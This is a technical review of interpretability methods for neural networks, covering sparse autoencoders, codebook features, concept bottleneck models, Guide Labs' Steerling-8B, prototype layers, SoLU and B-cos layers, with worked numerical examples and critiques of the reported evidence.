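### Different features from different seeds

If a sparse autoencoder finds the features a model uses, training it twice should give the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired features across the two autoencoders to maximize total similarity. A feature counted as shared if its encoder weights and decoder direction each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's (1 means the same direction).

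Autoencoders with 131,000 features for a layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30 percent of their features. Those with 32,000 features for the much smaller Pythia 160M shared 42 percent. Even among nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35 percent of the features in any one appeared in none of the others.

Many unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in the other autoencoder responded to something unrelated. One training run therefore misses interpretable features that another finds. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of what the model uses.

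The overlap was higher with longer training, with fewer features, and with the sparsity penalty described above instead of TopK. Earlier studies of smaller autoencoders with that penalty found more than 90 percent of features shared between runs on GPT-2. Agreement between runs would still not prove that the features are the real ones, for the same reason as with the latent dimensions of a VAE.

### Readable features from random networks

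Researchers often judge autoencoders by automatic readability scores. A language model writes a description of each feature from texts that activate it. It then uses only that description to predict whether the words marked in new texts are the ones that activated the feature.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied such scores to autoencoders trained on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also replaced each model's weights with random numbers of the same average and spread, which destroys everything the model has learned. Autoencoders trained on these random models often scored about as well as those trained on the originals, especially for the larger models. Scores fell to near chance only when each occurrence of a word got a new random vector.

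A likely explanation is that a random network preserves much of the structure of its input. Any one word is rare, so a feature that responds to a single word is sparse and easy to describe. In every layer of the random models, features responded mostly to one or a few tokens. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, but the readability scores didn't reflect this difference.

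Tests on artificial data are more direct because the true features are known. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), autoencoders recovered only 9 percent of the true features, although they explained 71 percent of the variance. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the true features.

### The case for discovery

Defenders of sparse autoencoders reply that the comparisons test the wrong use. Peng, Movva and colleagues argued in a 2025 paper (cited in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, 2026) that sparse autoencoders should be used to discover unknown concepts rather than to act on known ones. Difference in means and linear probes need examples of a concept, so someone has to think of it first. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that sparse autoencoders avoid this limitation and suggest that the two approaches could complement each other.

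For example, Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to misspelled variable names in three programming languages, as well as to division by zero and invalid inputs, but not to spelling mistakes in English prose. Few people would have thought to collect examples of such a broad category. When the researchers gave the feature a large negative value, Sonnet predicted the output of faulty code as though the fault weren't there. The case for using sparse autoencoders for discovery is stronger than for detection or steering, but a feature found this way still needs to be tested by changing its value, because features from random networks can also score well.

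Newer designs address some of the known faults. One fault is absorption, where a general feature such as "starts with L" may not activate on "lion" because a more specific "lion" feature activates instead. Matryoshka autoencoders learn features at several levels of generality, while archetypal autoencoders aim for features that stay the same between training runs. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, by the team that tested data quality and misleading correlations, allows that a future version might be useful even if current ones are not.

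### Codebook features: replacing the activations

Codebook features remove the gap between the model and the description by making the model use the description. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, inserted a codebook, a learned list of vectors called codes, after the attention heads or feed-forward networks of a trained transformer. The codebook compares an activation vector a with every code by cosine similarity and replaces a with the sum of the k most similar ones:

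a → Σᵢ cᵢ, over the k chosen codes.

Suppose a is (3.2, 0.9), k is 2, and the codes are (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2). Their cosine similarities to a are 0.96, 0.87 and 0.27, so the next step receives the sum of the first two codes, (3, 1). Any information in the difference between (3.2, 0.9) and (3, 1) is lost. Each code is either on or off, so, unlike in a sparse autoencoder, a weak activation cannot carry extra information.

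The whole network then trains further on its original task so that the other layers can adapt to the codes. An added loss term keeps the codes close to the activations they replace. When Tamkin and colleagues froze the language model and trained only the codebooks, performance was much worse.

They first tested the design on sequences from an artificial machine with 100 states, each of which could lead to ten others. Each feed-forward layer had only 128 neurons, yet separate codes represented the states and state-digit combinations. When a state's code was on, the machine was in that state 97.1 percent of the time, compared with 70.5 percent for the best single neuron. Replacing the codes for one state with those for another shifted the model's predictions almost entirely to the new state.

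However, this version used only one code at a time, and only 63.7 percent of the transitions it generated were valid, down from 96.8 percent without codebooks. With 128 codes active, 95.8 percent were valid, but a reader would have far more codes to follow.

The same trade-off appeared in a language model with 410 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia articles.

| Model | Loss | Next token correct |
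|---|---|---|
| No codebooks, 410 million parameters | 2.41 | 50.5% |
| No codebooks, 160 million parameters | 2.72 | 46.8% |
| Attention heads, 8 codes each | 2.74 | 46.7% |
| Attention heads, 64 codes each | 2.55 | 48.4% |
| Feed-forward networks, 100 codes | 3.03 | 42.5% |
| Feed-forward networks, 16 groups of 64 codes | 2.57 | 48.5% |

Tamkin and colleagues analysed the version with eight codes per head, which predicted about as well as an ordinary model less than half its size. They looked for codes that stayed active through texts on one topic, then forced those codes on while the model wrote. This raised the share of texts that mentioned video games from 2.5 to 75 percent, and the share that mentioned football from 7.5 to 95 percent. A simple word-based classifier counted the mentions, so these figures don't measure how good the texts were.

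The interventions show that the codes affect the output, but the codes don't fully explain it. With codebooks only on the attention heads, the feed-forward networks still add unrestricted vectors to the residual stream. Individual codes can also be puzzling. One code for fighting was active on "the" but not on "quarrel" right after it, perhaps because the model stores information at neighbouring words. Gao and colleagues note that it is still unclear how the design behaves in larger models.

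### CoCoMix: predicting concepts and feeding them back

In *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts*, Tack, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) trained a new model using concepts from an existing sparse autoencoder for the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. At each position in the training text, their method, CoCoMix, multiplies each concept's value by the gradient of GPT-2's prediction loss with respect to that value, and selects the concepts with the highest scores. The new model is trained to predict these concepts from its hidden state, as well as to predict the next token.

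It then uses its predictions. It keeps the highest concept scores zₜ, sets the others to zero and compresses the result into one vector:

ĉₜ = W · TopK(zₜ) + b.

The model inserts this vector after the hidden state, so the later layers read the sequence h₁, ĉ₁, h₂, ĉ₂ and so on.

In a model with 1.38 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, adding the concepts lowered perplexity from 14.3 to 13.9 and raised average accuracy on five tests from 48.7 to 49.7 percent. In a run with 200 billion tokens, CoCoMix matched ordinary training with 21.5 percent fewer tokens. However, each token takes more computation to process, because the later layers handle twice as many positions. Inserting extra positions without concepts helped less, so the gain doesn't come only from the added computation.

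The evidence for interpretability is weaker. When Tack and colleagues amplified a concept related to website addresses, the model completed a sentence about buying tickets with "Ticketmaster.com". The same concept had a similar effect in GPT-2, which suggests that it kept its meaning in the new model. But Tack and colleagues present only sample texts and report no success rate.

Unlike a codebook, the concept vector leaves the ordinary hidden states in place, so later layers can also use information that appears in none of the predicted concepts. A concept such as "website address" identifies one possible influence on the next word, but the rest of the hidden state is as hard to interpret as in any other transformer.

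## Concept and prototype layers that predictions must pass through

CoCoMix adds predicted concepts to a hidden state that remains as opaque as before. A concept bottleneck model instead predicts a list of named concepts and computes its output from that list alone. Prototype layers work similarly but use examples from the training data instead of named concepts.

### Predicting concepts first

Koh and colleagues formalised the design in 2020. One network, g, turns an input x into a list of concept scores, and a simple predictor, f, turns the scores into the output:

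ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ).

"Concept Bottleneck Models" applies these models to photographs of birds, with concepts such as wing colour, and to knee X-rays, with concepts such as bone spurs. The training data must include labels for the concepts as well as the right answers.

Barbiero (2026), in *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures*, points out that a basic concept layer performs the same operation as the encoder of a sparse autoencoder. A concept bottleneck differs in its training, which uses labels that fix each unit's meaning in advance. The predictor is usually linear, so a reader can multiply each concept score by its weight and add up the results. But g, which computes the scores, is still an ordinary deep network, and the scores don't show which part of an X-ray led it to detect a bone spur.

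Designers can train the two parts in three ways. In independent training, the predictor learns from the correct concept labels and never receives g's own scores. In sequential training, g learns first, and the predictor then learns from its scores. In joint training, both learn together by minimising

error in the output + λ × error in the concepts,

where λ is a constant that sets how much the concepts count. Independent training gives the predictor no reason to read anything into a score except the concept itself. However, the predictor then has no practice with g's mistakes, which it will receive as soon as the model is in use.

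### Correcting a concept

Because the output depends only on the scores, a person can correct a wrong score and recompute the output. Suppose a model grades the severity of arthritis from 0 to 4 with the formula

severity = 0.4 + 1.2 × (bone spurs) + 0.9 × (narrowed joint space).

It misses a bone spur that is plain to a doctor, who changes that score to 1.

| | Bone spurs | Narrowed joint space | Severity |
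|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own scores | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.24 |
| After the correction | 1 | 0.8 | 2.32 |

A doctor who recognises a bone spur can correct the model without knowing the right grade. Koh and colleagues found that such corrections made their models significantly more accurate.

In this example, the correction does not change the other score, even though a knee with bone spurs is also more likely to have a narrowed joint. Gao and colleagues describe a later variant by Vandenhirtz and colleagues that learns how the concepts occur together instead of predicting each one separately, so correcting one concept can also update the estimates for related ones.

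### When a score carries more than its name

Suppose a model must tell apart two species of bird that both have long bills, and "long bill" is its only concept. The concept is useless for this task. But g could learn to output 0.51 for one species and 0.52 for the other, and the predictor could compute

1000 × (score − 0.515).

This gives −5 for the first species and +5 for the second, which correspond to probabilities of about 0.007 and 0.993 that the bird belongs to the second species. The classification is nearly perfect, but anyone reading the scores would conclude that the model was unsure about the bill in both cases.

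Researchers call this leakage. It is the same problem as the private code between selector and predictor in rationale models, except that the information is hidden in decimal places instead of punctuation marks. Leakage also stops corrections from working. If a person changes the score to 1, the formula gives 485, so the model becomes certain that the bird belongs to the second species, regardless of its true species.

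In 2021 Mahinpei and colleagues showed that the scores of trained concept models carry information beyond their concepts, and that the obvious remedies don't fully remove it. Joint training directly encourages this leakage, because encoding extra information in the scores lowers the output error. In sequential training, g isn't trained to reduce that error, but its scores may still differ slightly between species by accident, and the predictor can learn to use the difference.

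Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. Multiplying the concept's score by its weight still gives its correct contribution to the output, but the name "sports" describes only part of what the score represents.

### Rounded scores, side channels and concept vectors

One remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1. The scores 0.51 and 0.52 then both become 1, and the code disappears. Rounding also removes real information about uncertainty, because the predictor can no longer distinguish 0.55 from 0.99. If the list of concepts is incomplete, accuracy falls too. Other codes remain possible, because with a hundred concepts and joint training, g could switch on an irrelevant concept to mark a species while adding little to the concept error.

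Another remedy is to leave the list of concepts incomplete and add a side channel, as Mahinpei and colleagues and later Havasi and colleagues did. The side channel is a set of unlabelled numbers z that the predictor receives along with the concepts c: ŷ = f(c, z). Because z can carry the extra information, the model has less need to encode it in the concept scores. But the predictor may come to rely mostly on z, in which case the concepts explain little of the prediction and correcting them barely changes it. Gao and colleagues describe training penalties that push the model to use the concepts as much as possible.

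Concept embedding models replace each concept's score with a vector, which can represent the concept in more detail. In Barbiero's description, the model computes a vector for each state of a concept, such as "present" and "absent", estimates how likely each state is, and scales the vectors by those likelihoods before the final step. This recovers accuracy that a single number per concept would lose. However, a vector can also hold far more information that the concept's name doesn't cover. A person can still set "bone spurs" to "present", but the network computes the vector this activates, which may differ from one X-ray to the next.

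### Concept layers for text

Sun and colleagues brought the side-channel design to language models in 2025 with CB-LLM. According to Gao and colleagues, CB-LLM trains the side channel adversarially to remove information about the concepts, so that the model has to get this information from the concept layer. In adversarial training, one network is typically trained to recover the concepts from the side channel while the main model learns to prevent this, which removes only the information that the first network can detect.

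The concept lists were short. Sun and colleagues used ChatGPT to define each dataset's concepts, such as world, sport, business and technology for AG News. Guide Labs considers such lists far too narrow for a general language model, which has to write about chemistry, tax law and football in any tone a user asks for.

### Steerling-8B

Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, released Steerling-8B in February 2026. It has about 8 billion parameters, and Barbiero calls it the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design. It is a diffusion model, trained to fill in hidden tokens in a text. When it writes, it fills in blocks of 64 tokens over several steps.

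The transformer itself is conventional apart from this. The concept module comes after its last layer, where an ordinary model would send the hidden state h straight to the output layer. The module computes an activation between 0 and 1 for each of 33,732 known concepts, which have names and labelled training texts, and 101,196 discovered concepts, which have neither. It keeps the 32 strongest known and 128 strongest discovered concepts at each position. Every concept has a learned vector, and the module adds up these vectors, each multiplied by its activation:

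h̄ = k̂ + û + ε.

k̂ is the sum for the known concepts, û is the sum for the discovered ones, and the residual, ε = h − k̂ − û, is what remains. Because the output layer is linear, every token's score splits exactly into the same three parts. The example below uses invented numbers for the token "risk".

| Part | Activation | Effect on "risk" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Risk and Danger" (known) | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
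| "Investing and Capital Markets" (known) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| A discovered concept | 0.7 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Residual | – | – | 0.6 |

The contributions add up to a score of 4.8. To measure how much of a prediction the concepts account for, Guide Labs takes the absolute values of the three parts and divides the sum of the first two by the total. In the example this is (2.1 + 2.1) / 4.8, or 87.5 percent.

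The average for the finished model is 87.6 percent, slightly higher than the "over 84%" in the release announcement, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026). This figure covers known and discovered concepts together, so, as in the example, a large part of it could come from unnamed directions. Because the share is calculated from absolute values, it can also overstate the concepts' contribution. If the known part were +6, the discovered part −5 and the residual +1, the concepts would get a share of 92 percent, although together they would add only 1 to the final score, the same as the residual.

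Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* reports that the model learned thousands of new concepts by itself. Even several thousand would be a small fraction of 101,196.

The concepts in an actual explanation are mostly topics. When a user asked whether to put all their savings into one stock, the model advised spreading the risk. The top concepts for one passage of its answer were "Risk and Danger", "Investing and Capital Markets" and "Retail Speculative Trading", followed by "Small Number Representations". These show what the passage is about but not why the model advised against the idea, because the computation behind that advice took place in the 32 transformer layers before the concept module.

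### What the residual changes

An earlier version, described by Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, had no residual. Its output layer received only k̂ + û, so every prediction had to go through the concepts. They reported that this constraint made little difference to accuracy.

Tests for the final model gave a different result. Guide Labs trained models with about 1.5 billion parameters, with and without the residual. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation, levelled off at about 31 percent without the residual, compared with 36 percent with it, and the company kept the residual. The later design also compresses the vectors of the discovered concepts to save memory, which may partly explain why the results differ from the earlier ones.

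This weakens the bottleneck considerably. Since ε is defined as h − k̂ − û, the sum h̄ always equals h. Barbiero's diagram of the architecture shows the module subtracting the concepts from the hidden state and then adding them back. Deleting the module from the finished model and connecting the transformer directly to the output layer would produce the same text.

The arithmetic is the same as when researchers add a sparse autoencoder's error back to its reconstruction. An edit changes the score only if the residual keeps its old value. Setting "Risk and Danger" to zero in the example then lowers the score by exactly 1.8. If the model recomputed the residual after the edit, the residual would rise by 1.8 and the score would stay the same.

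Steerling-8B differs from a model with an autoencoder attached mainly in its training. The transformer learned from the concept labels as well as the text. Parts of the residual were dropped at random during training so that the output layer could not depend on it entirely, and for most of the run the predicted known concepts were often replaced with the labelled ones. The known concepts therefore helped shape the model. There is less reason to say this of the discovered concepts, because the loss terms that define them don't alter the transformer. They are fitted to its hidden state, much as an autoencoder's features are.

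Guide Labs lists leakage as one of the failures its training must prevent. Replacing predicted concepts with labelled ones helps, because the output layer then learns what the plain label means. When the company phased out this replacement early in a smaller model, concepts matched their names much less well. But in the last stage of Steerling-8B's training, the company reduced the share of labelled concepts from one half to zero to prepare the model for normal use, where no labels are available. A separate penalty discourages the known and discovered parts from carrying the same information. It detects only linear relationships, and it does not measure whether a "sports" activation also contains information about gender.

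### Who named the concepts

Guide Labs built its list of concepts mostly with another language model. Mistral-Small-3.1, an open model with 24 billion parameters, tagged 44 million short passages, producing about 14 million different tags, such as "missing dog" and "missing pet incident". An algorithm grouped the tags into 80,000 clusters. The Mistral model rated each cluster's coherence, which eliminated about 17,000, and wrote names and descriptions for the rest. Merging near-duplicates left about 33,600 topics, to which the company added short lists of concepts for tone, demographic references and alignment. A smaller model then labeled all 11 billion passages in the main training data with these concepts.

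The labels are approximate. They record that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage but not at which word, so training combines the activations kₜ at the passage's tokens into the probability that the concept occurs at least once:

1 − Πₜ (1 − kₜ).

Activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.93. The model can match the label by activating the concept at any one token, even one a person would not choose.

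The Mistral model also did most of the checking. On a scale from 1 (absent) to 5 (central to the text), it gave the smaller model's labels for new passages an average of 2.94. Guide Labs counted scores of 2 or more as successes, although 2 means only a weak or tangential connection. People rated a sample of 50 passages at earlier stages of the process, and their scores were on average about 0.4 points higher than Mistral's.

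Because one language model may rate another's label highly even when it is fluent but empty, Guide Labs also ran a study with people. Nine annotators saw lists of words that were unusually common in passages with a given concept, but not the concept's name. They judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55 percent of cases, were borderline in 27 percent and were incoherent in 17 percent. In a second round, eight people rated how well different names fitted the words for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where each name came from.

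| Source of the name | Average fit (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Language model | 3.98 |
| Another annotator | 3.50 |
| A concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A neighbouring concept in the same subject area | 2.08 |

This is good evidence that the names suit the passages, though the sample is small. It doesn't test the model, because the word lists come from the training data. To check the concepts inside Steerling-8B, Guide Labs listed the tokens whose scores each concept raises most and asked the Mistral model how well they matched the concept's name. The average was 3.77 out of 5, where 3 means a partial match with many irrelevant tokens and 4 means a good match with a few irrelevant ones. The average was already 3.73 before the last stage of training, which included some training to make concepts favour related words. Until then no training term had directly rewarded such a match, so this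 is the most encouraging of the company's measurements. It would be more convincing if the judge had not been part of the process that produced the names.

### Steering with the concepts

If a concept's vector represents what its name suggests, adding it to the hidden state should make the model write about that concept. Guide Labs tested this with 72 concepts, using the Mistral model to grade the output from 0 to 2 on both how strongly the concept appeared and how well the text read. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two grades, which is low if either grade is low.

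| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Asking in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Adding the vector, after main training | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Adding the vector, after further training | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

After the main training run, about a third of the concepts never became active at any strength, because the model had not been trained with added vectors. The further training included them. Steering then did about as well overall as prompting had in the earlier test, expressing the concept more strongly but in worse prose. Sparse autoencoder features compared less well with prompting in *AxBench*, though the two tests used different models and concepts.

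These results don't confirm the exact split of the scores, because Guide Labs added the vectors in several of the transformer's layers, well before the concept module. When the company subtracted a concept about publishing, words like "ISBN" and "Penguin" became less likely, as intended, but "problem" and "breakpoints" also became more likely. The vector had been making those last two words less likely, an effect the concept's name doesn't suggest. The company now blocks such increases.

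### Cost and performance

The main training run used 1.2 trillion tokens and took about three weeks on 320 A100 chips, or roughly 161,000 chip-hours. Training then continued on another 150 billion tokens, with more mathematics and code. The table compares the resulting model with others of similar size. Compute is relative to Steerling-8B, and the average covers seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.

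| Model | Compute | Average score | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6 | 44.4 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 2× | 48.2 | 13.1 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 2× | 49.3 | 17.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 2× | 61.8 | 70.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4× | 67.3 | 67.5 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 5× | 60.4 | 46.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 16× | 60.0 | 48.7 |

Guide Labs emphasises that Steerling-8B is ahead of models trained with comparable compute. Of these, it outscores LLaMA2 and DeepSeek, but LLaDA, another diffusion model, scores about ten points higher than Steerling-8B. The lead over LLaMA2 and DeepSeek comes entirely from GSM8K, where Steerling-8B's score rose from 14.0 to 44.4 during the further training. On the other six tests it averages 52.9, against 54.0 for LLaMA2 and 54.6 for DeepSeek. All the models in the table are old by the standards of late 2026.

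Comparisons of this kind cannot show how much the concept module itself reduces performance, because the models also differ in their data and training methods. Guide Labs also trained much smaller models with and without the module, which is better evidence, and found that the module reduced performance slightly, by an amount that did not grow with scale. This result is plausible because the module makes up only about 4 percent of the parameters in the 8-billion-parameter model. With the residual in place, the output layer also receives the ordinary hidden state, so the module has little opportunity to make predictions worse.

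The company also argues that larger models become easier to understand, because all four of its interpretability measures improved with compute. These include how much of the prediction comes from the concepts and how well the concepts match their names. But all four measures cover only the final step from the hidden state to the output. They leave out the layers before that step, and a larger model usually has more of them.

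Nearly all the measurements of Steerling-8B come from its maker. Barbiero, who works at IBM Research, describes the architecture but does not evaluate it. A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, compares the design to a diffusion model with a sparse autoencoder before its output layer. It warns that training activations to match labels could make a model look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The warning is partly right. A concept does contribute to a token's score, provided the residual stays fixed, but the earlier layers could compute the answer in some other way and activate concepts that fit it.

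### Prototype layers

Some ideas are easier to show than to name. In 2019 Chen and colleagues introduced ProtoPNet, an image classifier that compares parts of a new image with prototypes, which are patches from its training images. The score for a class is

Σⱼ wⱼ sⱼ,

where sⱼ is the highest similarity between prototype j and any part of the image, and wⱼ is a learned weight. Suppose the class "cardinal" has two prototypes, a crest with weight 1.2 and a red breast with weight 0.8. An image with similarities of 3 and 0.5 gets 1.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 4. A reader can look at the matching patches side by side and see that the crest supplied 3.6 of the 4 points. No one has to label crests in advance.

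The sum is exact, but the similarities come from a deep network that converts both patches into vectors and measures how close the vectors are. The model shows that two patches match, but not whether they match because of shape, colour, texture or something in the background. As in class activation mapping, each vector can also depend on much more of the image than the patch shown.

Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that closeness between the vectors does not always match what people would call similar. Deliberately crafted changes to an image could distort ProtoPNet's comparisons, and so could the faint traces of JPEG compression. If most photographs of one species came from a website that compresses its images heavily, the network could match patches partly by their compression, while a reader who saw a crest in both patches would assume that it had matched the crests.

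Attaching labels to the prototypes makes the intended meaning clearer. In Barbiero's example, the concept "round" has an apple and a ball as positive examples and a fridge and a book as negative ones. The model classifies a new object as round if its vector is closer to the first pair than to the second. People can then inspect the examples and challenge a bad one. But the labels don't determine how the network measures closeness, so a red book could still count as round if the network places it near the apple because of its colour.

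## Neurons and layers changed so that single units can be read

In concept and prototype layers, people choose the labels or examples that give each unit its meaning. With SoLU, B-cos layers and very finely divided expert layers, units get their meaning from training instead. Designers change only the arithmetic inside a layer, hoping to make its units or their combined effect easier to read. In late 2026, several researchers argued that ordinary neurons were already fairly readable.

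### SoLU: making strong neurons suppress weak ones

Each neuron in a transformer's feed-forward network passes its weighted sum, x, through an activation function. A common choice is GeLU, which is close to x · σ(1.7x). It multiplies x by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on that neuron alone. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced σ with softmax:

SoLU(xᵢ) = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ).

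The multiplier is now the neuron's softmax share of the whole layer, so a strongly active neuron reduces the output of all the others.

| Inputs to four neurons | Softmax shares | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 4, 1 | 0.48, 0.02, 0.48, 0.02 | 1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02 |
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 0.95, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 3.79, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |

SoLU turns (4, 1, 4, 1) into roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature with its own neuron passes through almost unchanged, as in the second row, while a feature spread evenly over four neurons shrinks to a quarter of its size. If networks store extra features by superposition, SoLU makes this less useful, so training should move more features onto their own neurons.

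SoLU by itself made neurons look much more readable, but the models performed like ordinary models 30 to 50 percent smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. Elhage and colleagues then added layer normalisation after SoLU, subtracting the average of the layer's outputs and dividing by their standard deviation. With this step, SoLU models from 10 million to 50 billion parameters predicted text as well as ordinary models within 5 percent of their size, and training slowed by less than 1 percent. They did better than ordinary models at arithmetic and worse on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, but neither kind of model was consistently better across tests.

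### A blinded test of 660 neurons

Elhage and colleagues tested whether SoLU neurons were easier to read by comparing 60 random neurons from a SoLU model with 60 from an ordinary model at each of five sizes. For each neuron, one of the researchers spent a minute or two looking at about 20 passages that activated it strongly, without knowing which model the neuron came from. The researcher marked the neuron interpretable if a single rule, such as "any phrase relating to music", explained at least 80 percent of the strongest activations.

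In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 35 percent of ordinary neurons passed, compared with about 60 percent of SoLU neurons. In the 64-layer model, the figures were 33 and 42 percent. With 60 neurons per model, this gap is only about five neurons and could easily be chance, whereas the larger gap appeared at all four smaller sizes. Elhage and colleagues don't know why the benefit shrank. They suggest that neurons in a larger model may represent more sophisticated concepts, which people cannot recognise in two minutes, but SoLU's effect may also weaken with depth.

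Another 60 neurons came from a 16-layer model with the extra normalisation but without SoLU. Its share of interpretable neurons was about halfway between those of the ordinary and SoLU models, so part of the gain may not come from SoLU.

The readable neurons helped the researchers explore models. The researchers had made almost no progress in interpreting the first feed-forward layers of ordinary transformers, but in SoLU models they found early neurons that respond to a word in one particular language. Separate neurons respond to "die" in German, in Dutch and in Afrikaans, and none of them responds to the English word. In the middle layers, one neuron activates on numbers only when they count people. Some neurons in the last layers help to spell out words. One activates on "st" and makes "rag" more likely next, as in "stragglers".

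A one-layer model allows a stricter check of a neuron's label, because each neuron affects the output directly and almost linearly. One neuron activated on base64, a way of encoding data as strings of letters and digits. Its output weights raised the scores of random-looking strings in mixed case and lowered those of common English words. Both the text that activates the neuron and its effect on the output fit the label, which is better evidence than a list of passages that activate it.

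### What layer normalisation lets back in

Layer normalisation removed the loss in performance caused by SoLU, but it also undid part of the suppression. It divides a layer's outputs by their standard deviation, so when SoLU shrinks them all by the same factor, normalisation reverses the shrinking.

For example, one feature might have its own neuron while another is spread over two. This example leaves out the learned scale and offset that layer normalisation usually includes.

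| Inputs | After SoLU | After layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 3.79, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.37, 0.37, 0, 0 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |

After SoLU, the first feature's neuron is about ten times as active as either of the two neurons over which the second feature is spread. After normalisation, it is less than twice as active. The first feature still dominates if both occur together, but when the second occurs alone, later layers receive it at nearly full strength.

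Researchers inspect the activations before normalisation, but the rest of the network uses the ones after it. A feature spread across many neurons may therefore look like negligible noise to them and still have a large effect on the output.

Elhage and colleagues looked for such features by examining a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially when the words described body parts. One of them sorted about a thousand examples, with both weak and strong activations, by whether they fitted this interpretation. Among the weak activations, far more examples were unrelated to it after normalisation than before. The sorting was informal and not blinded, but the difference was striking. Elhage and colleagues concluded that SoLU makes some features easier to read but may make others harder to find than in an ordinary model.

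They also counted the result as moderate evidence for superposition, since performance recovered once features could share neurons again. That inference is plausible but indirect, because they had originally added the normalisation expecting it to improve training, and it may have done that too.

After publication, the researchers became more pessimistic about the blinded test. Strong activations show only whether a neuron has one meaning when it is strongly active. Further experiments made them doubt that this indicates much about the neuron in general, particularly once designers optimise for it, and they now consider the measure a poor guide for designing architectures. The original test gives another reason for doubt, because the annotator least willing to ignore small activations found the largest gain, from about 20 to 60 percent. SoLU shrinks small activations in the numbers annotators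 see, so a strict annotator would reward it most, even if normalisation later restored those activations.

### B-cos layers: an exact sum over the input

In 2022, Moritz Böhle and colleagues introduced B-cos layers for image classifiers. For any one image, these layers let a reader collapse the whole network into a single weighted sum over the pixels. They do not aim to give each neuron a single meaning.

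An ordinary unit computes w · x, the product of its weights and its input. A B-cos unit fixes the length of w at 1 and also multiplies by a power of the cosine of the angle between w and x:

output = |cos(w, x)|^(B−1) · (w · x).

With B = 1, this is an ordinary linear unit. With B = 2, the unit multiplies its usual output by the absolute cosine of the angle between its weights and the input, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The unit therefore produces a large output only when its weights resemble the input pattern.

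Suppose x is (3, 4), which has length 5, and B is 2. A unit with weights (0.6, 0.8) points in the same direction as x, so it outputs 5. A unit with weights (1, 0) would ordinarily output 3, but its cosine with x is 0.6, so it outputs 1.8. For this input, the layer acts like a linear layer whose weights are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, 0).

A second layer can be treated in the same way. If its one unit has weights (0.8, 0.6), its cosine with (5, 1.8) is 0.956 and it outputs 4.86. Multiplying the weights of the two layers gives a single list, (0.803, 0.612), and

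0.803 × 3 + 0.612 × 4 = 2.41 + 2.45 = 4.86.

The two input values therefore contribute 2.41 and 2.45, and the sum is exact. In a network of many such layers without added constants, the same multiplication gives

y(x) = W(x) x, where W(x) = W_L(x) … W₂(x) W₁(x).

An ordinary network with ReLU activations (which turn negative values into zero) and no added constants can also be written as W(x)x. The B-cos version is more useful because training pushes its weights to align with patterns in the image. The combined weights for a class therefore tend to look like the object, whereas those of an ordinary network often look like noise. Böhle and colleagues also gave each pixel six numbers, the red, green and blue values and 1 minus each of them, because a black pixel with only three values would be all zeros and could never contribute anything.

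The localisation test used grids of photographs from different classes and measured how much of the positive contribution to a class fell on the photograph of that class. The B-cos explanations did considerably better than common post-hoc methods applied to ordinary networks. Accuracy on ImageNet stayed close to that of conventional designs, though higher values of B gave sharper explanations and lowered accuracy somewhat. The grid test is a fair check on location, but it doesn't show which property of the object the network used.

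The sum is also exact only for the input it was computed from, because W(x) changes with the input. In the example, the first value contributes 2.41, but setting it to zero lowers the output by 3.22, from 4.86 to 1.64, because the remaining input (0, 4) is less well aligned with the weights. A pixel's contribution is therefore often a poor estimate of how much the output would change without that pixel. The sum doesn't explain what the hidden layers detect either, since it multiplies them all together.

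In 2025, Wang and colleagues extended the design to language models. They converted trained transformers by replacing ordinary linear transformations with B-cos versions, removing bias terms and training further on a particular task. The converted models' explanations scored higher for faithfulness than post-hoc ones, and the models performed about as well on the task as those given ordinary fine-tuning. Attention fits the design easily because, once its weights are known, its output is a weighted sum of values. But the explanation treats those weights as fixed, so it doesn't show why the model attended to one word and not another.

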